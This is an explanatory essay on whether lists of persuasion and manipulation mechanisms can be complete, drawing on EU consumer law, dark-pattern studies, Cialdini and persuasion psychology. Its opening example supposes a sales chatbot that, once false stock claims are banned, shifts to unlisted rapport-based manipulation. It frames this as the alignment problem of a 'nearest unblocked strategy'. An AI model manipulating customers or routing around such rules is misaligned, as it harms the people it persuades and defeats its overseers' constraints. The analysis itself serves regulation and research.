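# Can a List of Persuasion Mechanisms Be Close to Exhaustive?

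## What would it mean for a list of persuasion methods to be exhaustive?

Persuasion is the attempt to change what another person believes, feels or does by means that the person could, in theory, resist. Some persuasion gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, while manipulation exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways that degrade a person's decision-making. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) draw roughly this distinction in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, but add that it is hard to sustain in practice because many real conversations contain both.

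People who want to prevent manipulation usually write lists. Consumer law contains blacklists of sales practices, and researchers who check an AI system for manipulation often compare its output with a catalogue of named strategies. Such lists are easy to apply, but they have gaps, which matter most when the persuader has a reason to look for them.

Suppose a retailer sells laptops through a chatbot, and each week its software adjusts the chatbot to favour the wording that sold the most. The line that sells best is "only two left at this price", which is usually false. The retailer then bans false claims about stock. (The European Union may soon require this. The Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission proposed in November 2026, would outlaw fake "Only 1 left" claims in all circumstances, according to *European Commission Publishes Long-awaited Digital Fairness Act* (2026), by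 the law firm Lewis Silkin.) Over the following weeks, the chatbot starts to bring up the daughter whom the customer mentioned earlier and ask how her first week at university went before returning to the laptop. Sales recover to their earlier level. The new messages make no false claims about stock, and nobody at the company chose the new method.

A longer list might not have helped. A leaked draft of the EU proposal listed ten banned design practices, according to Mediafax's *Abonamente greu de anulat, reduceri false și notificări înșelătoare*, a Romanian news report. They include false claims about availability or popularity, pre-selected extras and confusing double negatives. Asking after somebody's daughter is not among the ten. The closest provision, elsewhere in the draft, would give users the right to switch off chatbot features that simulate a relationship to keep them engaged.

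### The substitution argument

Writers on AI alignment call the general problem "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes a system that rates X as its best option. If the designers add a penalty P that they think excludes X, the next-best option may well be X′, the option most similar to X that does not trigger P. The same argument can be applied to persuasion.

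1. The persuader selects its methods by their results, and a success counts the same whichever method produced it.
2. The rule blocks only the techniques on its list.
3. Some unlisted techniques work nearly as well as the listed ones.
4. The persuader can find those techniques.
5. Therefore a persuader held to the list will move to unlisted techniques and keep most of its influence.

Premises 1 and 4 describe the persuader. They fail for a salesman who understands why his employer banned the stock claim and stops bluffing altogether. Lawmakers do not count on persuaders responding that way. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) describes an anti-circumvention article in the EU proposal that covers any conduct, including interface design, that undermines compliance with its rules on digital fairness. The proposal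 also allows the Commission to expand the list of banned designs by itself, a power that lawmakers would not ask for if they thought the list was complete. Still, a legislator's expectation is not a measurement, and a better test of premises 1 and 4 is to train a system to persuade while someone enforces a list.

Premise 3 is about people rather than persuaders, and it could be false. *Nearest unblocked strategy* includes a case where the corresponding premise fails. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the centre square can check each remaining square and confirm that none serves the same strategic purpose. The problem returns only in "rich" domains, where nobody can be sure of having described all the neighbours of the forbidden option. Persuasion is obviously a rich domain at the level of wording, but the interesting reply is that at a deeper level it is much closer to tic-tac-toe.

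### Tactics, mechanisms and the reply

A countdown clock beside a price, a note that reads "only two left" and an email with the subject "offer ends tonight" are three tactics, meaning recognisable ways of wording or staging an influence attempt. Each makes a shopper think the chance to buy is about to disappear. The shopper then values the item more, or dreads missing out, and buys sooner and with less comparison. The process in the shopper's head is the mechanism, or informally the lever, and here it is perceived scarcity.

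Mathur and colleagues (2019), in *Dark Patterns at Scale*, crawled about 11,000 shopping websites for "dark patterns", interface designs that deceive or pressure users. They found 393 countdown timers, and they explained both timers and undated "limited time" messages by a bias towards scarce things. They classified a timer as deceptive if it reset with the same offer still valid, or if the offer remained valid after the deadline.

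Papers group these tactics differently. *DECEPTICON* (2025), a study of dark patterns aimed at AI agents that browse the web, puts urgency and scarcity in one category on the grounds that their mechanisms are similar. *A Comprehensive Study on Dark Patterns* (2024) puts low-stock messages and countdown timers in separate sub-categories of "social engineering". Grouping the three tactics under "perceived scarcity" is therefore a judgement about what they share, though a fairly natural one.

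The more general a rule is, the more tactics it covers. A ban on false countdown timers doesn't cover a false "offer ends tonight". A ban on creating a false sense of scarcity covers both, along with lines that perhaps no shop has used yet, such as "the factory stops making this colour on Friday". More general descriptions also make the list shorter. *A Comparative Study of How People With and Without ADHD Recognise* (2025) recounts that researchers who merged earlier catalogues of dark patterns assessed over 200 patterns and arrived at 64 types on three tiers, the upper two independent of context and technology.

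The social psychologist Robert Cialdini, in *Influence*, went much further. He spent nearly three years among salespeople, fund-raisers, recruiters and advertisers, often by answering job advertisements and taking the training under a false identity. He concluded that they use thousands of tactics, and that the majority fall under six principles: consistency, reciprocation, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. This is the classic source of what one can call the finite-mechanisms reply. Spelled out, the reply needs quite a few premises:

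1. Whatever changes a person's belief, attitude or action does so through some psychological mechanism.
2. The number of mechanisms is finite.
3. The number is small enough for someone to write the list out and check it.
4. Psychologists already know the mechanisms.
5. The mechanisms stay the same as media, persuaders and audiences change.
6. Someone applying the list can recognise a new tactic as a case of a listed mechanism.
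7. Therefore a persuader held to a mechanism-level list has little room to move.

Someone who gives this reply can accept most of the substitution argument. They agree that the persuader cares only about results and searches well, but deny that the search will find anything good. Premise 1 is close to true by definition, since a changed mind must have changed in some way. Premise 6 is a practical matter, and a troublesome one because the chatbot's question about the daughter could pass for ordinary friendliness. Premises 2 through 5 contain the psychological claims.

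Cialdini's own claim is too weak to support the reply. He wrote that "the majority" of tactics fall under his six principles, which could still leave a sizeable remainder. He also deliberately left out material self-interest ("I can give you a good deal") because he thought it was too obvious to need a chapter.

### Three ways to be close to exhaustive

"Close to exhaustive" can mean at least three things, and a list can do well on one while failing badly on another.

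Type coverage is the share of all distinct kinds of influence that a list names. Most people seem to mean this by "exhaustive", but it is nearly impossible to measure because nobody has a complete list of the kinds. Researchers can only compare a list with other lists, and a perfect score would show only that it contains everything in the others. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) sorted language models' arguments into 42 strategies and classed 11 of them as misaligned. They state in a footnote that they do not claim to capture every form of misaligned persuasion, and that they aimed to cover the main forms in earlier taxonomies and those most relevant to their setting.

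Use coverage is the share of influence attempts in a given body of conversations or texts that fall under some entry on the list. Its advantage is that people can measure it. For example, coders can go through a thousand sales chats, label each attempt from the list, and count how many fit no entry.

Coverage under optimisation is how little influence remains for a persuader who goes looking for whatever the list omits. It can be written as a ratio:

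**R = (largest effect available outside the list) ÷ (largest effect available at all)**

A low R means the list has good coverage. R is 0 if nothing outside the list works, and 1 if the persuader is just as effective without the listed methods.

The ratio is useful only with two restrictions. First, catch-all entries should not count. *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026) explains that Article 10 of the EU proposal prohibits online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers", alongside its blacklist of specific designs. Such a clause may be good law, but an entry that reads "and anything else manipulative" would bring R to zero on paper without helping anyone know what to look for. Second, R should compare only manipulative attempts, not honest argument. If a chatbot that can no longer bluff wins customers with accurate battery tests, it has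 not got round the rule. This restriction assumes that someone can tell manipulation from honest argument.

The following toy example uses invented numbers to show how much the three measures can differ. In it, each attempt uses a single mechanism, these five mechanisms are the only ones, and every use of them is manipulative.

| Mechanism | On the list? | Share of observed attempts | Rise in purchase rate (percentage points) |
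|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived scarcity | Yes | 50% | 10 |
| Social proof ("everyone is buying this") | Yes | 30% | 7 |
| Shame at refusing | Yes | 15% | 5 |
| Personal rapport | No | 4% | 8 |
| Curiosity | No | 1% | 2 |

Type coverage is three out of five, or 60%. Use coverage is 50 + 30 + 15 = 95%, which would be an excellent audit result. But the best method outside the list adds 8 points and the best method of all adds 10, so R = 0.8, meaning that methods outside the list can still achieve four fifths of the largest attainable effect.

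The effect of a ban on the listed methods depends on how the persuader responds. Before the ban, the observed mix of methods raises purchases by an average of about 8.2 points per attempt. If the persuader obeys the ban and changes nothing else, 95% of those attempts disappear and the average falls to about 0.3 points per original attempt, a 96% reduction. If the persuader switches to rapport every time, the average is 8 points, a reduction of about 2%.

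Higher use coverage also doesn't reliably lower R, because R depends only on the strongest method missing from the list. Adding curiosity to the list raises use coverage to 96% but leaves R at 0.8. Adding rapport instead raises coverage to 99% and cuts R to 0.2.

The example may be somewhat unrealistic, because a method that works so well might not stay so rare. Cialdini argues that salespeople who cannot get a yes soon drop out of the trade, so the tactics still in use have survived a long selection by results. If so, high use coverage among professionals is some evidence of a low R. But that selection took place among human sellers, who have limited memories and must be paid, so a method may be rare in the old records because it took too much memory or labor, not because it worked poorly. A shop assistant with a hundred customers a day cannot remember whose daughter has left for university,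 but a chatbot with stored conversations can do so at almost no cost. El-Sayed and colleagues include the retention of user-specific information among the model features that contribute to persuasion.

### Finite, few, known and stable

People who find the finite-mechanisms reply obvious often reason that the human brain is finite, so there can only be so many ways to influence it. This supports premise 2 but nothing further, because a finite set can still be too large to list. For example, there are 10 to the power of 400 possible hundred-word messages from a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Chess is finite too, just like tic-tac-toe, yet *Nearest unblocked strategy* treats it as too complicated for human players to identify the winning moves with certainty. The list of squares was useful in tic-tac-toe because there are only nine of them.

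So the reply depends on a separate claim that the mechanisms are few, and support for that claim has to come from psychology, chiefly from the idea that people rely on a limited number of mental shortcuts. Not every specialist accepts that the mechanisms are few. El-Sayed and colleagues worked at the level of mechanisms, and their table has just six headings, but they call an exhaustive list "infeasible" because of the high number of potential mechanisms and the lack of research on them. They therefore dispute both that the mechanisms are few and that they are known.

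One of those two can be true without the other. If there were only five mechanisms and psychologists had found four, the mechanisms would be few, but R would depend entirely on the fifth. The reply could also hold with thirty mechanisms still undiscovered, provided all of them were weak. It requires only that the known mechanisms include the strong ones. This is a weaker requirement than completeness but harder to check, since nobody can measure the strength of a mechanism they have not found.

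Stability is the easiest claim to overlook. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) states that the digital era has produced "new and more sophisticated ways of influencing consumers' choices". A defender of the reply can read these as new tactics that use old mechanisms, which is surely right for fake stock counters but less clear for a conversation that lasts for months and adjusts to each answer. The list can also become less exhaustive without any new mechanism, because the strength of the old ones may change. In the toy table, with rapport now on the list, R is 0.2. If chatbots proved much better than shop assistants at exploiting curiosity, and its effect rose from 2 points to 6, R would triple to 0.6.

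## Why think influence runs through a small number of psychological levers?

Psychologists have arrived at short lists of levers in two ways. Laboratory researchers studied why the same message persuades some people and not others, and Robert Cialdini observed salespeople at work. Their lists differ, and each supports a different part of the finite-mechanisms reply.

### Endless variables, five processes

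The laboratory theory is the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed in 1981. "Elaboration" means thinking about a message. According to the model, people can change their minds whether they think hard or barely think at all, but they do so through different processes. One earlier theory held that people must learn a message before it can persuade them, but experiments found that people often learned a message without changing their minds, or changed their minds without learning it. Another held that people persuade themselves through their own thoughts about a message, which didn't explain how people who weren't paying attention could be persuaded.

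In *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, Petty and Briñol (2008) state the model in nearly the same form as the reply. They use "variable" for any feature of the speaker, message, audience or setting that can differ between occasions, such as the speaker's expertise or the listener's mood. They write that the number of variables is "endless", but that each affects attitudes through "a finite set of processes", of which they name five.

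A variable can change how much people think. Petty, Wells and Brock found in 1976 that distraction made strong arguments less persuasive and weak arguments more persuasive, because it interrupted favourable thoughts about the strong arguments and unfavourable thoughts about the weak ones.

A variable can also bias the direction of thinking. When Chaiken and Maheswaran (1994) gave attentive readers an ambiguous message, the readers had more favourable thoughts about it if they believed it came from an expert.

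The effect on people's confidence in their own thoughts is less obvious. Tormala, Briñol and Petty (2006) asked people to read about a new pain reliever called Confrin, and only afterwards told them the author was either a federal agency that researches medical products or a 14-year-old writing a class report. When the author was the agency, people who had read strong arguments liked Confrin more, but people who had read weak arguments liked it less, because they now had more confidence in their low opinion of it.

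In one of the remaining two processes, a variable serves as an argument. For example, an attractive model is some evidence that a beauty product works, but no evidence that a bank is sound. In the other, a variable serves as a simple cue for people who are unwilling or unable to think. They may just count a message's arguments and agree more when there are more, even if the extra ones are weak.

These five have a better claim to completeness than most lists because they come close to covering every possibility. If people are persuaded without thinking about a message, whatever moves them counts as a cue. If they do think about it, the influence has to come through how much they think, what they think, how they regard those thoughts, or what they accept as a reason. It is hard to imagine even a new technique changing attitudes in any other way.

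However, this completeness comes partly from entries that are more like broad categories than single mechanisms. Under "simple cue", Petty and Briñol include mere association, rules of thumb such as "I feel good, so I must like it", and mistakes about the source of one's mood. They class confidence as one of several "structural features of thoughts", along with how quickly thoughts come to mind, and their summary of the process ends with a small catch-all, "or other structural features". A consumer regulator could accept all five processes and still not know what to look for in a chatbot's messages.

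The experiments also can't establish that the list is complete, because each shows only that one process occurs. Petty, Briñol and Tormala added confidence only in 2002, about twenty years after the original model, and *Persuasion*, an overview in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, calls confidence a "recently discovered new contributor". Petty and Briñol concede in a note that other psychologists classify the processes differently, among them Kruglanski and Thompson, who argue for a single process.

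### Cialdini's six principles, and a seventh

The model is a theory of attitudes, meaning people's general evaluations of things, but a salesperson may not need to change anyone's attitude to make a sale. In an experiment by Regan (1971), a confederate, Joe, gave some participants a bottle of cola and later asked everyone to buy raffle tickets. Those who had received the cola felt that they owed him something. They bought more tickets than the others, and those among them who disliked Joe bought as many as those who liked him, according to Rhoads and Cialdini's handbook chapter *The Business of Influence*.

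Psychologists call saying yes to a request "compliance." To study it, Cialdini trained undercover in sales with the kind of companies that sold encyclopedias, vacuum cleaners, portrait photographs and dance lessons. He also read sales manuals, interviewed practitioners, and talked to some of the people who work against them, such as police fraud squads and consumer agencies. The table gives one result for each of his six principles, all from Cialdini (2001), an article in *Scientific American*.

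| Principle | What someone did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocation | A veterans' charity enclosed free address labels with its appeal | The success rate rose from 18% to 35% |
| Consistency | A restaurant receptionist asked callers "Will you please call if you have to change your plans?" and waited for an answer | No-shows fell from 30% to 10% |
| Social proof | Fifteen people, instead of one, stood in a street looking up at nothing | The share of passers-by who joined in rose from 4% to 40% |
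| Liking | People collecting for charity on a campus added "I'm a student, too" | Donations more than doubled |
| Authority | A man who crossed the road against the light wore a suit and tie | The number of pedestrians who followed him rose by 350% |
| Scarcity | Telephone sellers mentioned, truthfully, a coming shortage of Australian beef | Purchases more than doubled |

Small changes in wording or dress had these large effects, so it is understandable that people think Cialdini's six principles are the main levers. In an article that the American Association for Physician Leadership reproduces, Cialdini writes that persuasion appeals to "a limited set of deeply rooted human drives and needs".

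The results show that the six principles work, but they don't measure how much the principles leave out. The evidence for coverage is Cialdini's statement that the principles cover the "majority" of thousands of tactics. The introduction to *Influence* gives no figure for that majority and does not mention anyone else independently sorting the same tactics.

Cialdini left some gaps in his list deliberately. He omitted material self-interest, although he often saw salespeople appeal to it, "sometimes honestly, sometimes not". A fake discount appeals to this motive. In an interview for Paychex's *The Seven Core Principles Behind the Art of Influence* (2021), he also mentioned that one can pay people, punish them, order them about or trick them, but he prefers methods without these drawbacks. That is a sensible way to choose topics for a book on persuasion, but a rule against manipulation needs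 to cover tricks.

Other gaps seem accidental. The opening chapter of *Influence* describes an Arizona jeweller who couldn't sell some turquoise until an assistant misread a note and doubled the prices. Tourists then bought all of it. Cialdini explains this by a rule of thumb, "expensive = good". The same chapter describes an experiment in which Ellen Langer asked people waiting for a photocopier to let her go first. Sixty percent agreed to the bare request, and 93% agreed when she added "because I have to make some copies", although this gave them no real reason. Neither lever is an obvious case of reciprocation, consistency, social proof, liking, authority or scarcity.

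In 2016 Cialdini added a seventh principle, unity, in his book *Pre-Suasion*. Unity is a shared identity, such as belonging to the same family, nation or close-knit team. The marketing writer Roger Dooley recounts in Neuroscience Marketing's *What is Unity, Cialdini's 7th Principle?* that only two years earlier he had asked Cialdini whether he would add anything to the six, and Cialdini had declined. In one illustration of unity, Cialdini sent questionnaires to his students' parents, and often fewer than 20% replied. When he offered each student one extra point on one test if the parents replied, 97% did.

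It isn't clear how much this addition weakens the reply. Cialdini wrote that no cultural or technological change had prompted the addition, and that unity "was hiding beneath the surface of my data all along". Dooley (2016) suggests in the podcast episode *Unity* that liking and unity form a continuum, so perhaps the old list already covered unity under liking. But the parents' questionnaire fits badly there, because liking, as Cialdini describes it, concerns the person who makes the request, and the extra point presumably did little to make the professor more likeable. If unity was in the data from the start, then Cialdini, who knew those data best, overlooked a major principle for about thirty years.

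The finiteness of Petty and Briñol's list is hard to combine with the practical detail of Cialdini's. In their chapter in *Six Degrees of Social Influence* (2012), Petty and Briñol treat Cialdini's principles as variables, each of which can work through several processes. Scarcity, for instance, may act as a cue or may make people think harder. They say that variables are endless and that only the list of processes, which includes "simple cue", is finite, so nothing in their model implies that Cialdini's list must stop at six or seven.

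### The selection argument

Cialdini's other reason to trust his list is that sales methods have long been kept or dropped according to how well they worked. He and Kelton Rhoads give the full argument in their handbook chapter, roughly as follows.

1. Salespeople, fund-raisers, lobbyists and similar professionals earn their living by getting people to comply.
2. Those whose methods work stay in business. Those whose methods fail either drop them or go out of business.
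3. The survivors teach their methods to trainees.
4. Over time, therefore, the strongest and most adaptable methods accumulate.
5. A careful observer of those methods can work out the main principles by which people decide to comply.

Cialdini (2001) calls this "a kind of natural selection". The argument matters to the reply because it bears directly on R. It gives us reason to think the methods missing from the professional repertoire are missing because they are weak.

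There is some evidence that selection does this. Rhoads and Cialdini cite a 1995 study by Cody, Seiter and Montagne-Miller in which each of the six principles significantly raised purchases when clothing-store clerks used it. One can also look at persuaders whose income doesn't depend on results. Health campaigns often stress how many people drink too much or take drugs, and according to Cialdini many such campaigns increase the behaviour, because they tell the audience that everyone is doing it. Nobody pays the writers of these campaigns per abstainer, which may be why a method that backfires has lasted so long. (Cialdini doesn't draw this comparison himself, and it is only suggestive.)

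Still, selection can only keep methods that somebody has tried and can pass on, which is why the word "adaptable" matters in step 4. A salesman who knows that a customer has just quarrelled with her brother may have a very effective opening, but he can't teach it to a trainee who will meet different customers. Sales manuals will therefore be full of methods that work fairly well on nearly everyone.

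Selection in commerce also favors techniques that win immediate agreement. Petty and Briñol report that attitude changes based on simple cues can be powerful in the short term, but tend to fade sooner and withstand counter-arguments less well than changes based on careful thought. The habits of encyclopedia salesmen are therefore weak evidence about the best way to change beliefs over the long term. Rhoads and Cialdini claim evidence for "at least six" universal principles and deny having found them all.

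### Which limits does an automated persuader share?

People looking for good ways to persuade others have had little time, poor memories, limited money and reputations to protect, and software shares only some of these limits.

Memory is the clearest difference, as in the example of the customer's daughter. A chatbot also doesn't have to train anyone, so its methods don't need to be simple enough to teach or even have a name. If a certain order of topics works on retired engineers in the evening, software can adopt it without anyone noticing the pattern.

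Time limits both the persuader and the customer. A vacuum-cleaner salesman may have an hour in somebody's living room, while a chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once and continue each for months, but the customer's patience is as short as ever. This partly supports the reply, because Cialdini explains the principles by the customer's limits. People use shortcuts because they cannot analyse everything they meet, and he expects them to use shortcuts even more as life speeds up. A better persuader doesn't remove that weakness or change its nature.

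Software lowers some costs of persuasion more than others. It saves the wages for each attempt, but gifts and discounts cost as much as before. In a 1992 study by James and Bolstein, 52% of people completed a mailed survey that came with a $5 cheque, compared with 23% of those promised $50 afterwards. An automated mailer would have to pay the same $5. But two hours of patient free advice is also a gift, and it costs far less to give through a chatbot than through a human adviser. If people feel indebted to software at all, reciprocation may become much more common, but this would be greater use of a lever already on the list.

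Concern for reputation restrains only persuaders who want repeat customers. Some classic tactics leave people surprisingly willing to deal with the persuader again. Cialdini and Ascani (1976) asked one group of students to give blood once, and 33% agreed. They first asked a second group to donate every week for a year, which everyone refused, and 55% then agreed to donate once. At the blood centre, 84% of the second group were willing to leave a phone number for future requests, compared with 43% of the first. A company that sells through a chatbot under its own name also has reason to avoid tactics that leave people angry, perhaps a stronger one, since a single leaked transcript could embarrass it everywhere. A swindler who renames his online shop every month has no such reason, but swindling is old, and Cialdini probably learned something about swindlers' methods from his interviews with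 fraud squads.

So automation most relaxes the limits set by memory and wages. The professional record is still decent evidence that the list is missing few strong methods that work quickly and cheaply on strangers. It is much weaker evidence about slow methods that depend on knowing one person well.

A defender could answer that tailoring a message to a person is not a mechanism of its own. Petty and Briñol take this view. They describe a 1985 experiment by Snyder and DeBono in which people who care about social approval responded more to advertisements about image, while people guided by their own values responded more to advertisements about quality, and they explain such effects through the same five processes. This is a good defence of the five processes. It does less for Cialdini's list, because telling a quality-minded customer about quality doesn't require any of his principles. (It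 may also be perfectly honest, in which case it wouldn't count towards R.)

### Do the levers stay the same?

The most direct evidence on stability compares countries rather than periods. Morris, Podolny and Ariel asked Citibank employees in four countries what they considered when a colleague requested help. The Americans mainly considered what the colleague had done for them recently. The Chinese considered whether the colleague was connected to someone in their own group, especially someone senior. The Spaniards considered whether the colleague was connected to their friends, and the Germans considered whether the official rules required them to help. Cialdini (2001) assigns these answers to reciprocation, authority, liking and consistency respectively, and concludes that all societies seem to follow the same rules of influence but weight them differently.

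Some of these assignments fit poorly. The restaurant's callers were being consistent with a promise of their own, whereas the German employees were following their employer's rules. Rhoads and Cialdini, who describe the same study, attribute the Chinese answer to loyalty within a small group, which sounds at least as much like unity as like authority. If the labels can be applied this loosely, the list will seem stable almost regardless of what people do. Even if the labels are right, different weights are a problem for a fixed list, because R depends on how strong the unlisted methods are, so it could be low in Spain and high in Germany.

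Of the reply's four claims, the elaboration likelihood model supports "finite" and "few", and probably "stable", but only for attitudes and only at a level too general to base a useful ban on. It supports "known" less well, because confidence was identified late. Cialdini's fieldwork supports "few" for most commercial tactics but provides no evidence on "finite", and the late discovery of unity counts against "known". His cross-cultural evidence gives some support to "stable", provided the weights can vary. The selection argument supports "known" in the weaker sense the reply needs, that the known mechanisms include the strong ones, but only for human sellers making quick requests. It cannot support "stable", because a new kind of persuader changes which methods survive.

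## What counts as one mechanism, and does the level of detail decide the answer?

Petty and Briñol count five processes behind persuasion, and Cialdini counts seven principles. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, count only one. Much of the difference comes from how finely they divide the same events. This is a problem for the finite-mechanisms reply, which depends on there being few mechanisms.

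### One process or five

Kruglanski and Thompson were responding to the elaboration likelihood model and to a similar theory by Chaiken and Eagly. Both theories describe two routes to persuasion, one through arguments for people who think carefully and one through cues for people who don't.

Kruglanski and Thompson deny that these are different processes. In their example, Dr Smith, an environmental expert, says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and should be banned. One listener already believes that anything that thins the ozone layer should be banned, so she takes the claim about freon as evidence and agrees. Another has no such belief about ozone but thinks that experts are right, so he takes Dr Smith's expertise as evidence and agrees. On the two-route view, an argument persuaded her and a cue persuaded him. Kruglanski and Thompson say that both listeners followed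 the same process, starting from an "if-then" belief, noticing a fact that satisfied the "if", and drawing the conclusion.

Kruglanski and Thompson also propose a test of whether cues and arguments persuade through separate processes. A Tylenol caplet may contain a bigger dose than a Tylenol tablet, but at equal doses the shape makes no difference to a headache, so nobody would call them two medicines. Similarly, a particular cue may be simpler or more relevant than a particular argument, or come earlier in the message. If researchers equalise such differences, and people's motivation and mental capacity then change the effects of cues and arguments in the same way, there is no reason to count two processes. Kruglanski and Thompson present new data that they consider consistent with this.

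Defenders of the two routes can point to results that look very much like the product of two processes. According to Petty and Briñol, adding weak reasons to a message makes it more persuasive to people who aren't thinking about it and less persuasive to people who are. It would be odd for one process to produce opposite effects from the same reasons. But a single-route theorist could answer that inattentive readers apply the rule "many reasons, so probably true", attentive readers apply the rule "bad reasons, so probably false", and both are drawing inferences from evidence.

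The timing of a speaker's credentials leads to a similar disagreement. Petty and Briñol count two processes, because credentials bias thoughts when they come before a message and change confidence when they come after it. Kruglanski and Thompson already list order of presentation among the ways pieces of evidence can differ, so they could accept the same experiments and count one process under two conditions.

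Mere association, which Petty and Briñol include among the low-effort processes, is harder to explain as part of a single process of inference. Someone who warms to a brand because its advertisements always come with pleasant music may not have inferred anything. If association works without inference, the single-process account is incomplete at any level of detail.

*Persuasion* recounts that early researchers favored simpler theories and tended to study one process for each variable (they assumed that emotion, for instance, worked by classical conditioning) until the inconsistencies became so numerous that the field "faced collapse". Kruglanski and Thompson avoid this problem partly by working at "a more abstract level of analysis". Their single process has many adjustable features, including the relevance, complexity and salience of the evidence, and an open-ended range of motives, from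 self-esteem to economic well-being. A persuader therefore has as many options under their theory as under the five-process one.

Petty and Briñol accept that other classifications are possible but defend theirs as the most useful. It probably is for their purposes, because they want to predict how durable a new attitude will be and whether it will guide behaviour. An auditor, who wants to know which messages to stop, may need a different one.

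### When are two mechanisms the same?

Philosophers of science have argued about the same problem with diseases and mental faculties. Richard Boyd introduced the influential view that the members of a natural category share a cluster of properties, which some mechanism holds together. Onishi and Serpico (2021), in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*, explain how this view is meant to guide scientists. On this view, psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if it turned out to result from two kinds of mechanism, and merge major and minor depression if both turned out to result from one.

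This would give the finite-mechanisms reply an objective way to count if nature alone determined where one mechanism stops and the next begins. But Craver (2009) argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that convention is "partly but ineliminably" involved in deciding where a mechanism ends and whether two mechanisms belong to the same type.

Onishi and Serpico divide Craver's objection into three problems. First, no fixed boundary separates the parts of a mechanism from the surrounding factors that influence it. Second, no level of abstraction is fixed, and two mechanisms that match in outline can differ in detail. Third, causes and conditions don't match one to one. In HIV infection, several causes can lead to the same condition, which then produces the symptoms, while in tertiary syphilis the same cause can lead to different conditions. Which of these someone should count depends on the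 classification's purpose, such as prevention, treatment or explanation.

Fake stock counters and fake deadlines can be counted as one mechanism or two. A psychologist explaining the purchase can count one, the fear of missing out. An inspector trying to prevent the deception has to count two, because she needs stock records to expose the counter and the next day's price to expose the deadline.

*Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds* (Taylor, 2018) describes how this kind of disagreement can continue without any new facts. Dan Weiskopf and Edouard Machery disagree about whether "concept" names a single kind of thing. Weiskopf points out that people keep all their concepts in long-term memory. Machery agrees but replies that different sorts of concept probably follow different rules for storage and retrieval. Weiskopf accepts a broad similarity as enough, while Machery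 wants a more detailed one. Machery would drop "concept" from psychology, and Paul Griffiths would do the same with "emotion". Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether either is a natural kind.

Even a complete map of the brain might not settle how many mechanisms of persuasion there are. Patients such as Henry Molaison showed that the conscious recall of facts and events relies on different brain structures from other forms of memory, and scientists split the category of memory as a result. Craver (2004), in *Dissociable realization and kind splitting*, writes that neuroscientists commonly assume that such a discovery requires a split, and he explores the limits of that inference.

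The count is still not arbitrary. The similarity between two tactics is a matter of fact, even though how much similarity is enough to group them depends on the purpose of the list. Suppose shoppers who had learned to distrust fake deadlines also began to ignore fake stock counters, without anyone having mentioned counters to them. That would be a good reason to put the two tactics under one entry, whatever the list was for.

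The level of detail affects some measures of exhaustiveness more than others. In the invented figures for the laptop retailer, the list included three of five mechanisms, a type coverage of 60%. If the retailer splits perceived scarcity into limited time and limited quantity, the list includes four of six, or 67%. If it instead splits the unlisted rapport into flattery, shared interests and personal questions, the list includes three of seven, or 43%. Customers behave the same way in each case, so use coverage stays at 95%, and R stays at 0.8 as long as the strongest unlisted method still adds 8 points. A claim that a list covers most "kinds" of influence therefore means little unless its author says how finely the kinds are divided.

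### One message at four levels

Suppose a customer has told the retailer's chatbot that his daughter has just started university. He chooses a laptop, and the chatbot writes: "Nine out of ten parents of first-year students add the three-year warranty." One can describe this message at four levels.

| Level | Description | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | States what share of similar customers bought the warranty | Whether sales records support "nine out of ten" |
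| Principle | Social proof | Whether the message appeals to what other people do, and whether they really do it |
| Process | A simple cue, or an argument | Very little from the transcript, because the answer depends on how hard the customer was thinking |
| Logical division | Changes a belief, rather than a desire or the available options | Whether the price or the choice of products changed |

A rule against false purchase statistics is easy to enforce, but the chatbot can easily avoid it by writing "all her flatmates will have one" instead. The social-proof entry covers both, but not "I'd hate her to lose her essays in exam week". Other entries at the same level, such as fear or rapport, might cover that line if the list includes them.

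A list of processes may already be complete, at least for attitudes, but the auditor can no longer tell from the text alone which process is at work. A tired customer takes "nine out of ten" as a cue to follow the crowd, while a careful customer may treat the same words as an argument, since other parents presumably know how often students drop their laptops. An experimenter could vary how much attention customers pay and measure the effect on sales, but this is impractical for an auditor who may have ten thousand transcripts to review.

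The logical division is the most complete. What people do depends on what they believe, what they want and what options they have, so anything that changes their actions must change at least one of the three. Habit and distraction fit too, if we describe them as changes in which beliefs and desires are active at the time. But this division is nearly useless to an auditor. An accurate battery test and the warranty line both change beliefs, so the division can't separate the messages she should worry about from those she should welcome.

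The finite-mechanisms reply assumes that mechanisms are few and that someone can recognise a new tactic as a case of a listed mechanism. Both premises must hold for the same list, but the first is most plausible for processes and logical divisions, and the second for principles and groups of similar tactics. A defender of the reply can easily switch between these levels without noticing.

Cialdini's level of detail is a reasonable compromise. An auditor can remember seven principles and find many examples of them in a transcript, but any argument that a list at this level is complete has to rest on observation.

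People who draw up lists often try to avoid the choice by adding a catch-all entry such as "other manipulative techniques". Catch-alls can have more specific-sounding names, and one way to detect them is to check whether any manipulative message would fall outside the entry. Hardly any would fall outside "exploits a cognitive bias or misrepresents information", because that is close to a definition of manipulation, whereas many would fall outside "perceived scarcity".

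Catch-alls do have uses. A judge who has read a particular chatbot's messages and heard both sides can reasonably decide whether the messages were manipulative in a way the legislature did not foresee. Researchers who sort messages can also learn from an "other" category if they write down what they put in it. But a persuader who finds a new method will probably have used it on many customers before anyone rules on it.

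### The Google DeepMind map

A list can also combine levels, with broad headings for coverage and specific entries beneath them to show what to look for. El-Sayed and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and several other institutions, made such a list for AI systems that produce text. Their list has six mechanisms and 37 "model features" that contribute to them. They also graded the mechanisms by the risk of "process harm", meaning damage to a person's own decision-making, whatever that person decides.

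| Mechanism | Contributing model features | Risk of process harm |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Believable answers regardless of context; unmarked realistic synthetic content; misrepresented identity; fake expertise | Higher |
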